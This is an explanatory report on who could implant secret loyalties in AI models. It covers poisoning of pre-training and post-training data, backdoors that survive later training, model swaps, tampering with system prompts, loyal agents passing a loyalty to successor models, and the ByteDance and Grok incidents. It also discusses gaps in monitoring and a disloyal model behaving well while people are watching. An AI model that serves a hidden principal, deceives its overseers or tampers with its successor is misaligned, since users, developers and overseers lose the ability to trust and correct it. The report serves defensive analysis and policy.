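# Who Could Implant Secret Loyalties in AI Models: Rogue Employees, Executives and Foreign States Compared

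## What a secret loyalty is and who could be behind one

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs suit the developer, rather than from instructions written line by line. Researchers cannot yet tell from the weights everything that a model will do, so a model could serve its users well while also serving someone they don't know about.

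*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. It calls that actor the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the same work, also requires that someone, the implanter, caused this tendency deliberately. "Loyalty" here describes the model's behavior and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

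Kwon and colleagues classify such loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. For example, an assistant that handles a firm's email and has a very narrow loyalty behaves normally except when a message contains one agreed phrase. If the loyalty is very broad, the assistant checks every message for a chance to help its principal. Action-space breadth is the model's freedom to choose what to do. With no freedom, the assistant always does the same thing, such as forwarding a copy of the message to an outside address. With a great deal of freedom, it might soften a critical report about the principal, leave a rival's invoice unanswered, or do nothing because an auditor is copied in. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, worries most about loyalties that are broad on either dimension.

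### Neighbouring problems

Some models consistently favour a country, a party or their own maker. In *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider deliberately planted political bias of this sort the least worrying form of subversion, because testers can find it by asking sensitive questions repeatedly. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on the other companies, but the study found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. For xAI the effect was 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned everyone else. Repeated testing detected a bias of that size,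 but a user reading a handful of answers would not notice it. The experiment could not determine whether the developers intended the bias, caused it by accident or had nothing to do with it, and even a bias that is hard to see is a secret loyalty only if someone intended it.

A company can also state a loyalty openly. Developers publish specifications that set out how their models should behave, and a specification could tell a model to recommend the company's own products. Customers and regulators could then read the rule and object to it. Kwon and colleagues therefore think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but that secret ones also need technical work. Existing specifications mostly discourage such loyalties. OpenAI's, as quoted by Finke and Casper, forbids the model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and Anthropic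 has written that it does not want Claude to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help. Leaders who secretly implanted a loyalty to themselves or their company would be breaking a public promise of this kind, even if they owned every system involved.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Whoever plants an ordinary backdoor decides in advance both the trigger and what the model will do. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, argues that with a secret loyalty the implanter instead supplies a goal and the model works out what would serve it. The model therefore has to represent who the principal is and what they want, recognise an opportunity and estimate the risk of exposure. Banerjee and Aarne think the difference lies mainly in how capable the model is. On their view, the same tampering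 that produces a crude triggered response in today's model might produce a lasting goal in a stronger one. The two accounts are compatible, since a narrow trigger with a fixed action is one extreme of the range that Kwon and colleagues describe. A backdoor of that kind counts as a loyalty only if the action benefits a principal.

Training can also produce goals that nobody wanted, which researchers call misalignment. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a hidden goal from its content. An employee could tamper with training data to make a model loyal to that employee. A badly designed training reward could also make a model loyal to the chief executive by accident, in which case nobody implanted the loyalty. xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, may be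 an example of such an accident.

Someone who deliberately implants a loyalty has to alter the data, code or weights, and may leave traces in logs and change histories. The prospect of losing their career or liberty can also deter them, while deterrence doesn't work on accidents. But an implanter can study a company's tests and adapt to them. Banerjee adds that the list of plausible principals is short enough to check, with roughly 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 if auditors include every technical insider with access to training systems. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive. These are one researcher's rough estimates, and checking a single name thoroughly may still be expensive.

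### The state of the evidence

Nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), so the evidence is indirect. In a laboratory study, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave openly available models a hidden loyalty to one politician. Banerjee and Aarne point to a real attack on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and the text later allowed users to get round the model's safety rules. This was data poisoning, the addition of training examples meant to cause hidden behaviour, and one person did it without any access to the company. The attack did not make the model loyal to anyone, so it shows that an outsider can plant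 hidden behaviour through training data but leaves open whether anyone could implant a loyalty this way.

The remaining evidence comes from security analysis and from comparison with fraud and espionage in other organisations. The lack of recorded cases is weak reassurance, because a successful secret loyalty would go undetected.

Opinions on what current models could do with a secret loyalty go out of date quickly. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone over long periods and across many situations. Writing alone, Banerjee argued that catastrophic harm requires a model to meet three conditions. It must acquire the loyalty its implanter intended, be able to conceal it, and be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. Banerjee thought models had met the first condition or nearly so, was least sure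 about the second, and expected the third to be met once AI could do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Models therefore already hold some of the positions from which a disloyal one could do lasting damage, though these figures are not evidence that any model is disloyal.

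### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model. Staff collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the first and largest training stage, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet behave like an assistant.

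In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples, then reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Most of the data for this stage comes from private sources, as Banerjee and Aarne note, so outsiders can seldom access it. Developers typically alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until the results meet their specifications.

Engineers then build the trained weights into a larger product. They add filters, tools such as web access, and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Deployment can mean release to the public or use only inside the company. Either way, developers collect feedback and keep updating the model long after it is first deployed.

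AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little oversight, now do much of this work. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its systems as of November 2026. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the broad direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but someone who watched only their colleagues for signs of tampering would now miss most of the work. Outsiders see even less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how companies develop and safeguard their most advanced models as limited, particularly for models used only internally.

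### Implanters, principals and the three actors

The person who implants a loyalty in a model may not be the one who benefits from it. If an engineer tampers with a model for a foreign intelligence service, the engineer is the implanter and the state is the principal. A chief executive might be both. Investigators who discovered a loyalty to some politician would know whom it served, but might not know who implanted it. Banerjee thinks the technical work will probably be too hard for one researcher without substantial help from AI, and expects attackers to direct an automated researcher to do it. In that case, the implanter is still the human who directs the AI.

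Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign service as motives for a lone employee to act against the company. Such an employee knows the internal systems and the gaps in monitoring. Junior engineers who handle training data every day may attract less notice than a senior manager who suddenly takes an interest in it. But a lone employee has only their own permissions and expertise, and risks prison. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but to Banerjee and Aarne's knowledge, no court has applied it to an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

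Executives are insiders too, but their rank often lets them override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that ought to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. None of those cases involved an AI model, so they are evidence of what executives will attempt and conceal, but hardly of whether implanting a secret loyalty would work. Banerjee is most concerned about company leaders and states, partly because leaders will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

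States have the most money and the most experienced operatives. A foreign state can break into a company's network, recruit someone on its staff or compromise a supplier, and a state with legal authority over the company can also try to compel it to cooperate. If exposed, a state faces diplomatic costs and possible retaliation, which are milder than prison. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity and insiders as moderately likely. Both ratings are expert judgements, not based on a count of past attempts. Banerjee and Aarne also consider terrorist organisations, whose limited skills would probably confine them to crude poisoning of public data.

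### Access, resources and detectability

Access means what an actor can change in a model or its surroundings, and whose permission they need to do it. Someone who can edit training data has more access than someone who can only read it, and more still if they can edit it without a colleague's approval. An executive may personally hold few technical permissions but be able to grant them to someone else.

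An attacker's resources are skill, money, time and accomplices. Good access reduces the need for them. An employee who already works on post-training data doesn't have to break into a network, while a foreign intelligence service may spend months gaining the same access. Accomplices bring skills and permissions, but each one might also reveal the plan.

Detectability concerns who could notice the tampering, and whether they could do so before release or only afterwards. Before release, colleagues, security staff and auditors could notice it. Afterwards, users, outside researchers and rival companies can also examine the model's behaviour, though few of them can see how it came about. Detection also depends heavily on the implanter's position in the organisation. An engineer who spots a suspicious change by a colleague can report it to a manager, but if the chief executive was behind the change,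 everyone with the power to investigate may work for the chief executive.

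## The points in a model's development where a loyalty could enter

The point at which a loyalty enters a model narrows down who could have put it there. Outsiders can contribute to the public text used in pre-training, but almost everything after that happens inside the company, on private data and machines. A loyalty added early also has to survive months of further training, most of which a change made just before release avoids.

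### Public pre-training data

Anyone who publishes on the open web can contribute to pre-training text. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts that at about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training dataset. But such attacks, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", give outsiders little control. Outsiders cannot tell whether their text will pass the developer's filters and be selected for training, or what the model will learn from it.

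Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual weights), to find out how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success in this experiment therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

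Banerjee and Aarne used the result to work out how good a filter would have to be. They put the average poisoned document at 1,150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must submit a thousand times as much, roughly 287 million tokens or 250,000 documents. That would be about 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens used to train a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs only 29 million tokens. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the total for the 99.9% filter to 420 million tokens and the share to 0.00042%. With either average, an attacker facing a very good filter would still need to supply only a small fraction of the training corpus.

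The arithmetic rests on untested assumptions. The hypothetical model is almost 400 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, and Banerjee and Aarne assume that 250 documents would still suffice. They also leave out the harmless text that a strict filter would discard, and losing that text might persuade a developer to loosen the filter. More importantly, Souly and colleagues planted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger, rather than a loyalty that would serve someone. They left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data and whether any of it would survive realistic post-training.

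In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. They trained small models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. A trigger was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt worked. On the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. That model scored about the same as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tests.

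However, 0.1% of that corpus was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, still ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the less reliable trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, against 20% in a comparable run with the full half million. A backdoor that does something useful and survives post-training may therefore require far more text than the filter calculation suggests, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much more.

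Poisoned text stays in the corpus, and a developer that records the source and date of each document can find it again. Tracing a web page to its author is harder. If the developer discovers the problem after pre-training, it can hope that later training weakens the behaviour, or it can pay to retrain the model without the text.

### Private post-training data

Because most post-training data is private, someone implanting a loyalty usually has to be an insider or work for a firm that supplies training examples. But Banerjee and Aarne note that some developers train on users' ratings of answers, so a coordinated group of users outside the company could reward the answers it wants.

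An insider has much more control than someone posting text on the web. Insiders may know how the filters work and can see which data the company uses. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly, because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet and underestimate the risk from their own staff. An attack can require very few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

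Tampering at this stage is easier to trace. The examples are in the company's own storage, its logs may show who added them, and crude ones contain the trigger in plain words, though subtler ones may not. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the poisoning worked. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that an attacker might split the poison between pre-training and post-training so that each part looks harmless on its own. For data like this, a record of who added a file may be more useful than a careful review of its contents.

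A company can remove the effect of bad training examples by going back to a version of the model saved before it was trained on them and repeating the later training without them. This is much cheaper than repeating pre-training, but the company must first notice that something is wrong and identify the bad examples.

### Wrong generalisation and later training

A model can memorise a trigger and a fixed response, but not a loyalty that is useful in many situations, because the implanter cannot list all of those situations in advance. The implanter has to train on examples and hope that the model learns the intended rule from them.

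Lamerton and Roger measured the difference on a model with 7 billion parameters. A fixed trigger and phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Their narrow loyalty, which made the model encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, took about 60,000 conversations and still activated in only about 70% of the test conversations where it should have.

The loyalty could also spread to the wrong people. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model without contrasting examples, it favoured other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly politicians similar to the principal. They think the model had learned a loyalty to a category instead of a person, though they suspect their automated judge overcounted and the true figure is nearer 13. Betley and colleagues found a more drastic case of wrong generalisation, in which models trained on insecure computer code endorsed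 violence and the enslavement of humans by AI. Someone who wanted a quiet preference for one government but got general hostility would have a model that no company would release.

But wrong generalisation may not be much of an obstacle. When the training data included contrasting examples, Lamerton and Roger's models favoured the wrong politician at most once in 100 conversations. Models also already contain a good deal of information about possible principals. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI attributed Grok 4's looking up of Elon Musk's opinions to the model's knowledge of its own origins. Reliability looks like the bigger weakness. In unfamiliar conversations run by an automated auditor, the three main models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of runs, and versions trained on more diluted data showed it in 3% or fewer. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced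 attacker with better data could close this gap.

A backdoor must also survive later training, and experiments disagree on whether it does. Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German-language backdoor with a stand-in for safety training. In an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought its success rate below 30%. But the stronger backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training barely changed during post-training, with success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. Its success rate was also higher in larger models, rising from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion.

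Differences in the training data can explain these conflicting results. The stand-in for safety training taught the models to answer German questions in English, which is close to the opposite of the planted behaviour, while Hu and colleagues used ordinary clean data unrelated to their backdoor. The second case is closer to that of a developer that does not know what a loyalty consists of, and so cannot train against it directly. The same research agenda also cites work by Clarke and colleagues in which diluting poisoned data with clean data strengthened some backdoors.

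It remains unclear whether a broad loyalty would last. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and leave open whether behaviour that adapts to circumstances would be as durable. An implanter could try to make the model protect its loyalty during later training, but would then have to instil a second hidden tendency without anyone noticing the first.

### The stored weights

Someone who acts at the end of development avoids much of this trouble. In a model swap, the implanter trains a disloyal version separately and substitutes it for the one the company approved. This requires a copy of the weights, computing power, and either permission to change the files the company serves to users or the authority to have someone else change them. The implanter has more control than training data allows, and can test the substitute and correct its mistakes before anyone else uses it. Auditors who examined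 the approved model would learn nothing about the one in use.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers save versions of a model throughout training and record how well each performs, so crude changes to the weights show up as a sudden drop in performance. A carefully trained substitute would perform normally, but it would have a different hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents and that changes if even one weight changes. A company that regularly compares the hash of the model in use with that of the approved model should notice a swap, unless the implanter can also alter the approved record. This check is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare.

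The company can undo a swap quickly by restoring the approved file. The company's next release would also replace the disloyal model, so the implanter would have to repeat the swap. But any software or training data the disloyal model had already produced would remain in circulation.

### The system prompt

Changing the system prompt doesn't require training the model. An employee with permission to edit the prompt can add an instruction in ordinary language, which will then be included in every conversation that uses it. The employee controls the exact wording but cannot be sure the model will comply, because earlier safety training may lead it to refuse. The instruction may also be missing from products that use other prompts, and colleagues may remove it when they rewrite the prompt for unrelated reasons.

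Anyone who can read the system prompt can find an openly worded instruction to favour someone, and a change history would show who wrote it. Some developers publish their system prompts, although outsiders cannot easily confirm that the published text is the one in use. Banerjee and Aarne raise a less visible possibility, in which the prompt contains the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. The added text might then look harmless. This would require tampering with both the model and the prompt, leaving separate evidence of each, and restoring the old prompt would stop the behaviour without removing the backdoor.

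### AI agents that help build the next model

AI agents that write training code, generate examples or filter data already have much of the access that a human implanter would want. An employee who had only an account and an agent with suitable permissions could instruct the agent to tamper with the next model. The quality of the result would depend on the agent's skill. But an instruction clear enough for the agent to follow would also be clear enough for a person reading the logs to understand.

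The other danger is an agent that is already disloyal. It could alter code, or it could pass on its loyalty through synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model. Banerjee and Aarne take the second possibility seriously because of an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model with a particular trait generates data unrelated to that trait, a second model trained on the data may still acquire the trait. So far the effect works only if both models derive from the same base model, and the traits in the experiments were simple, such as a favourite animal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists whether a goal-directed loyalty can spread this way as a question that still needs research.

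### How a loyalty could outlast the model

A secret loyalty may not carry over when a company trains a new model, so an implanter may have to repeat the work and risk exposure again. If agents did most AI research, an agent with the secret loyalty could take over this task. It would have to understand how the company trains and monitors its models, change the data or code for the next one, and keep the change hidden. If it succeeded, the new model would have the same loyalty, would probably be more capable, and would help build the model after it. The implanter would have acted only once, and by the time anyone became suspicious, the original evidence might be several model generations old.

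This is the main reason some researchers think the danger becomes severe once AI does most AI research. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar argument about models that acquire bad goals by accident. Companies openly intend to automate AI research, including safety research, and without safeguards a model with hidden goals would have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor. If this is right, a patient implanter would want the first loyal model to behave impeccably while people still check most of the work.

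The loyalty could fail to pass from any model to its successor. It might generalise a little differently in each new model until it no longer served the principal. Agents that were only just capable of the task would probably need many attempts and a great deal of computing power, which people or monitors might detect. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne thought it unlikely that models could yet tamper with a successor. These are reasons to doubt that the first attempt would succeed, but they are less reassuring about later attempts because the models would keep improving.

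By late 2026, AI agents were doing much of the work of building models, but people still set the broad direction and made the major decisions. This does not show whether an agent could alter a training run unnoticed, but agents have more opportunity to do so with each task a company hands over to them. Automation also means that fewer people see what a company's leaders ask for.

Removing a loyalty that had passed through several models would be slow. The company would have to identify the last uncompromised version and rebuild from it, leaving out code and data that the compromised models had produced. Without records of which model produced what, it might not know which version to rebuild from or what to leave out.

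### Which routes suit which actor

Outsiders can most easily influence a model through public pre-training data, but this route gives them the least control. A model swap gives far more control and is easier for people who can grant permissions as well as use them. The comparison below is a judgement based on the access each route requires, not on recorded cases.

| Point of entry | Lone employee | Company leaders | States |
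|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-training data | Can publish text like any outsider, and may know how the filters work | Have little reason to use it, since better routes are open to them | Can publish text on a large scale and deny responsibility |
| Private post-training data | A natural route for staff who already handle the data | Can order or approve changes, but probably need skilled help | Need a recruit, a stolen account, a compromised supplier or legal pressure |
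| Stored weights | Difficult without rare permissions or weak approval rules | Can authorise a replacement or give someone else access | Need deep access to the network or a well-placed insider |
| System prompt | Easy with editing rights, but colleagues may read the change | Can order a change and limit who sees it | Need an insider or a stolen account, or legal power to demand a change |
| AI agents | Can misuse the agents they work with, but leave instructions in the logs | Can obtain agents with wider permissions and less monitoring | Can take over an account or use a recruit, and can afford to wait for results |

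## A lone employee acting against the company

An employee who acts alone cannot use management's orders as cover and gets no money or expertise from a foreign intelligence service. The employee's one major advantage is a job that already allows changes to part of a model or the systems around it, so the harm they could do depends heavily on which job they hold.

### Three jobs with different access

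Companies divide the work in different ways, so what follows describes typical positions and not any particular firm.

A data engineer maintains the software that collects, filters and stores training text. Working alone, the engineer can often add documents, loosen a filter or exempt a source from it. But other people decide how to train on the text, and the finished model appears months later, so the engineer can't easily check whether the added documents had any effect. Colleagues who review the filtering code would normally see a loosened filter, and storage logs would record a new file. But hardly anyone would read the documents themselves, because there are far too many.

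A post-training researcher works with much smaller datasets that shape behaviour more directly. This person can edit examples, change the rules for scoring answers and train trial versions of the model. The trials matter most, because the researcher can check whether the intended behaviour has appeared and correct the data if it hasn't. However, more people see this work. Colleagues train on the same datasets, evaluation staff compare each version with the last, and an unexplained training run uses chips that other staff want.

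An employee who controls deployment decides which model file and system prompt the public gets. Changing the prompt may take minutes. Replacing the model is much harder for one person, who would first need a disloyal version, and training is a separate job. Other engineers can see the change history, and users get the altered version immediately.

Of the three, the post-training researcher seems best placed to implant a loyalty that adapts to circumstances. The person in charge of deployment can act faster, but alone can do little more than add instructions that colleagues can read.

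### What one person lacks

The narrow loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment took about 60,000 training conversations. Writing that many by hand, at one a minute, would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. A language model can write them instead, but the employee would still have to run that model, store its output and train the target model on it. All of this normally happens on the company's machines, which keep records. Training a frontier model would also take far more computing power than training the small one in the experiment.

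Few employees understand the whole process of building a model, and a company can keep it that way. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting data filtering between teams, so that one looks for spam, for example, and another for hidden messages. They admit that this slows the work, may make the filters worse and concentrates power in the few people who still see everything.

Review by colleagues works best on code, where each change has an author and a stated purpose. Training examples are harder to judge. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Betley and colleagues in which a model learned both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from training data that contained neither, so a reviewer could read every example in such a dataset and find nothing to object to.

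Even an employee who successfully implants a loyalty has to hand the model on to others. Banerjee gives the example of a year-long training run in which someone implants a loyalty in the ninth month. During the remaining three months, colleagues unaware of it could accidentally train it away. Acting at the very end would avoid this, but a lone employee rarely controls the schedule, and training has no dependable end because developers continue it after release.

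### Help from AI assistants

Because of these limits, Banerjee thinks one researcher would probably need substantial help from AI, and expects an attacker to wait until AI systems can do AI research largely by themselves. Such a system would supply the missing expertise and most of the labour. The employee would also not need to recruit accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan.

Capable assistants would also narrow the skill gap between the three jobs. A data engineer who has never trained a model could ask an assistant to design the examples. The engineer would gain skill but no new permissions, unless the company had given the assistant wider permissions than the engineer has.

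An attacker who relies on an AI assistant has to give it clear instructions, which Banerjee thinks people probably can't disguise easily. A company could therefore concentrate on what its staff ask AI systems to do. Those requests should remain readable even if the systems' own work becomes too sophisticated for people to follow.

But a person or a reliable monitor has to pick out the right message. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues report for Anthropic, people read about one in 2,000 of the activity records that automated monitors flag. The assistant might also refuse to help. The employee would then need a helpful-only model, an internal version trained without the usual refusals. A company can restrict access to those models more tightly than access to the coding assistants that most engineers use every day.

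### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of one person interfering with model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Tian Keyu, a graduate student, was an intern on its commercial technology team. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, by Wang and Jin, describes an internal memo in which the company accused Tian of altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a research project's training runs.

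On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering, but on a smaller scale. He said that he had used OpenAI's GPT to write a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs, and that he had used the program about five times in roughly ten days. Former colleagues then circulated a long reply, backed by three named witnesses. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng, summarises the reply. The colleagues say that the interference lasted four months and affected first a project that used no more than 100 chips, and later Goku, a much larger effort to build a video-generating model.

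According to the colleagues, the Goku team spent May to July trying to trace intermittent faults. They could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was the cause, and Tian took part in their meetings about it. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, also relays a Chinese press report that the engineers responsible could not find the cause. On 30 July, while investigating another fault, a team member happened to notice altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day the team found what looked like more sabotage code in Tian's personal folder.

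The interference went on for between ten days and four months before anyone identified it, depending on whose account is right. Once the team had found the altered code, tracing it took about a day. 杨 (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* that Tian has said he lost access to the company's systems soon afterwards.

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. It informed his university and two industry ethics bodies, according to SCMP's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, and sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) after he repeatedly denied wrongdoing. The company also rejected online rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, said the incident did not affect its commercial projects or large language models. In these statements, ByteDance did not announce any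 change to who could edit shared training code.

This was sabotage, and neither side suggests that Tian made a model loyal to anyone. The team searched because training runs were failing, and the search still took a long time. A secret loyalty that left performance intact would be harder to detect, because nobody would have a reason to check the login records.

The former colleagues also make an accusation that comes closer to a secret loyalty. They say Tian offered them an image model to test as the product of his own project, when it was really PixArt, a model anyone can download, and that he altered their prompts so they would not notice. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new accusations when 凤凰网科技 published its article. If this accusation is true, a single intern swapped one model for another on a small scale inside the company, and testers who saw only the model's pictures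 did not realise until they went back over events later.

### Grok's system prompt

Two incidents at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, took place at the deployment stage. In one, in February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok 3, contained an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok 3 had been public for less than a week. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, saying the employee had thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

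At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the Grok account that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company did not identify who was responsible, although its remedies were aimed at staff. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

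Users caught both changes quickly because both were crude. The February instruction was in plain words that users could get Grok to reveal, and the May change affected conversations unrelated to its subject. An instruction that applied only in rare circumstances could have lasted longer.

Neither incident has been shown to involve a secret loyalty. The February instruction favoured Musk, xAI's owner, but no public evidence shows that he asked for it or that the employee meant to do more than protect the company's reputation. Outsiders also have only xAI's word that an employee acted alone, and its investigators worked for Musk.

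### Motives and warning signs

Personal grievance and ideology are the two motives on Banerjee and Aarne's list that fit an employee acting alone. ByteDance says Tian resented how his team shared out computing resources. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free resources for other researchers, and called this a vigilante act. If he was sincere, he broke the rules because he believed he was putting something right. Someone who implanted a loyalty for ideological reasons might feel the same way.

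An employee motivated only by a grievance is more likely to commit sabotage than to implant a secret loyalty, because breaking something is a far easier way to take revenge than training a model to serve a principal. A lone employee who implanted a loyalty would probably want something lasting from it, such as money, influence or the success of a cause.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) explains that malicious insiders are well placed to cause harm because their employers trust them and they know how the organisation's security works. Martin and Mercer consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence agency, recruits and directs them, which would make the lone employee the lesser problem. They also describe personnel security, the practice of checking that people with access are and remain trustworthy, as immature compared with cyber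 security, and say that many of its usual methods have little evidence behind them.

Screening staff for malicious intent can also cast suspicion on many innocent people. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff, one of them malicious, a method that flags 90% of malicious people and only 5% of honest ones would probably flag the culprit, along with about 50 innocent colleagues. Real warning signs are unlikely to be as accurate. Signs such as open resentment may justify a closer look at someone's recent changes, but they can't establish guilt. At ByteDance, a login record identified Tian, and his colleagues' opinion of his character played no reported part.

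A manager may still be able to prevent trouble by dealing with the grievance. Tian says team members had complained to their leader about the other intern, without result.

### Punishment and deterrence

Anyone caught tampering with a model can expect to lose their job, but the criminal penalty is hard to predict. In the United States, a conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the accused intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government. In August 2026, a federal judge overturned former Google engineer Linwei Ding's convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved this. His convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, as ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports. An employee who serves no government falls outside the espionage provisions, and one who alters a model without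 copying anything may not have stolen trade secrets either.

That leaves the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which Banerjee and Aarne consider untested in such cases. One difficulty is that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), people do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. The Act separately punishes intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, but prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a model counts as damaged if it still works well but also serves someone else.

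Courts in Beijing have ruled very differently in two cases. In Tian's case, a court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and made him forfeit his wages, but rejected its much larger claim for damages. ByteDance has appealed. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reported that legal experts had suggested criminal charges were possible if the evidence showed intentional damage. In the other case, a court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls it the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

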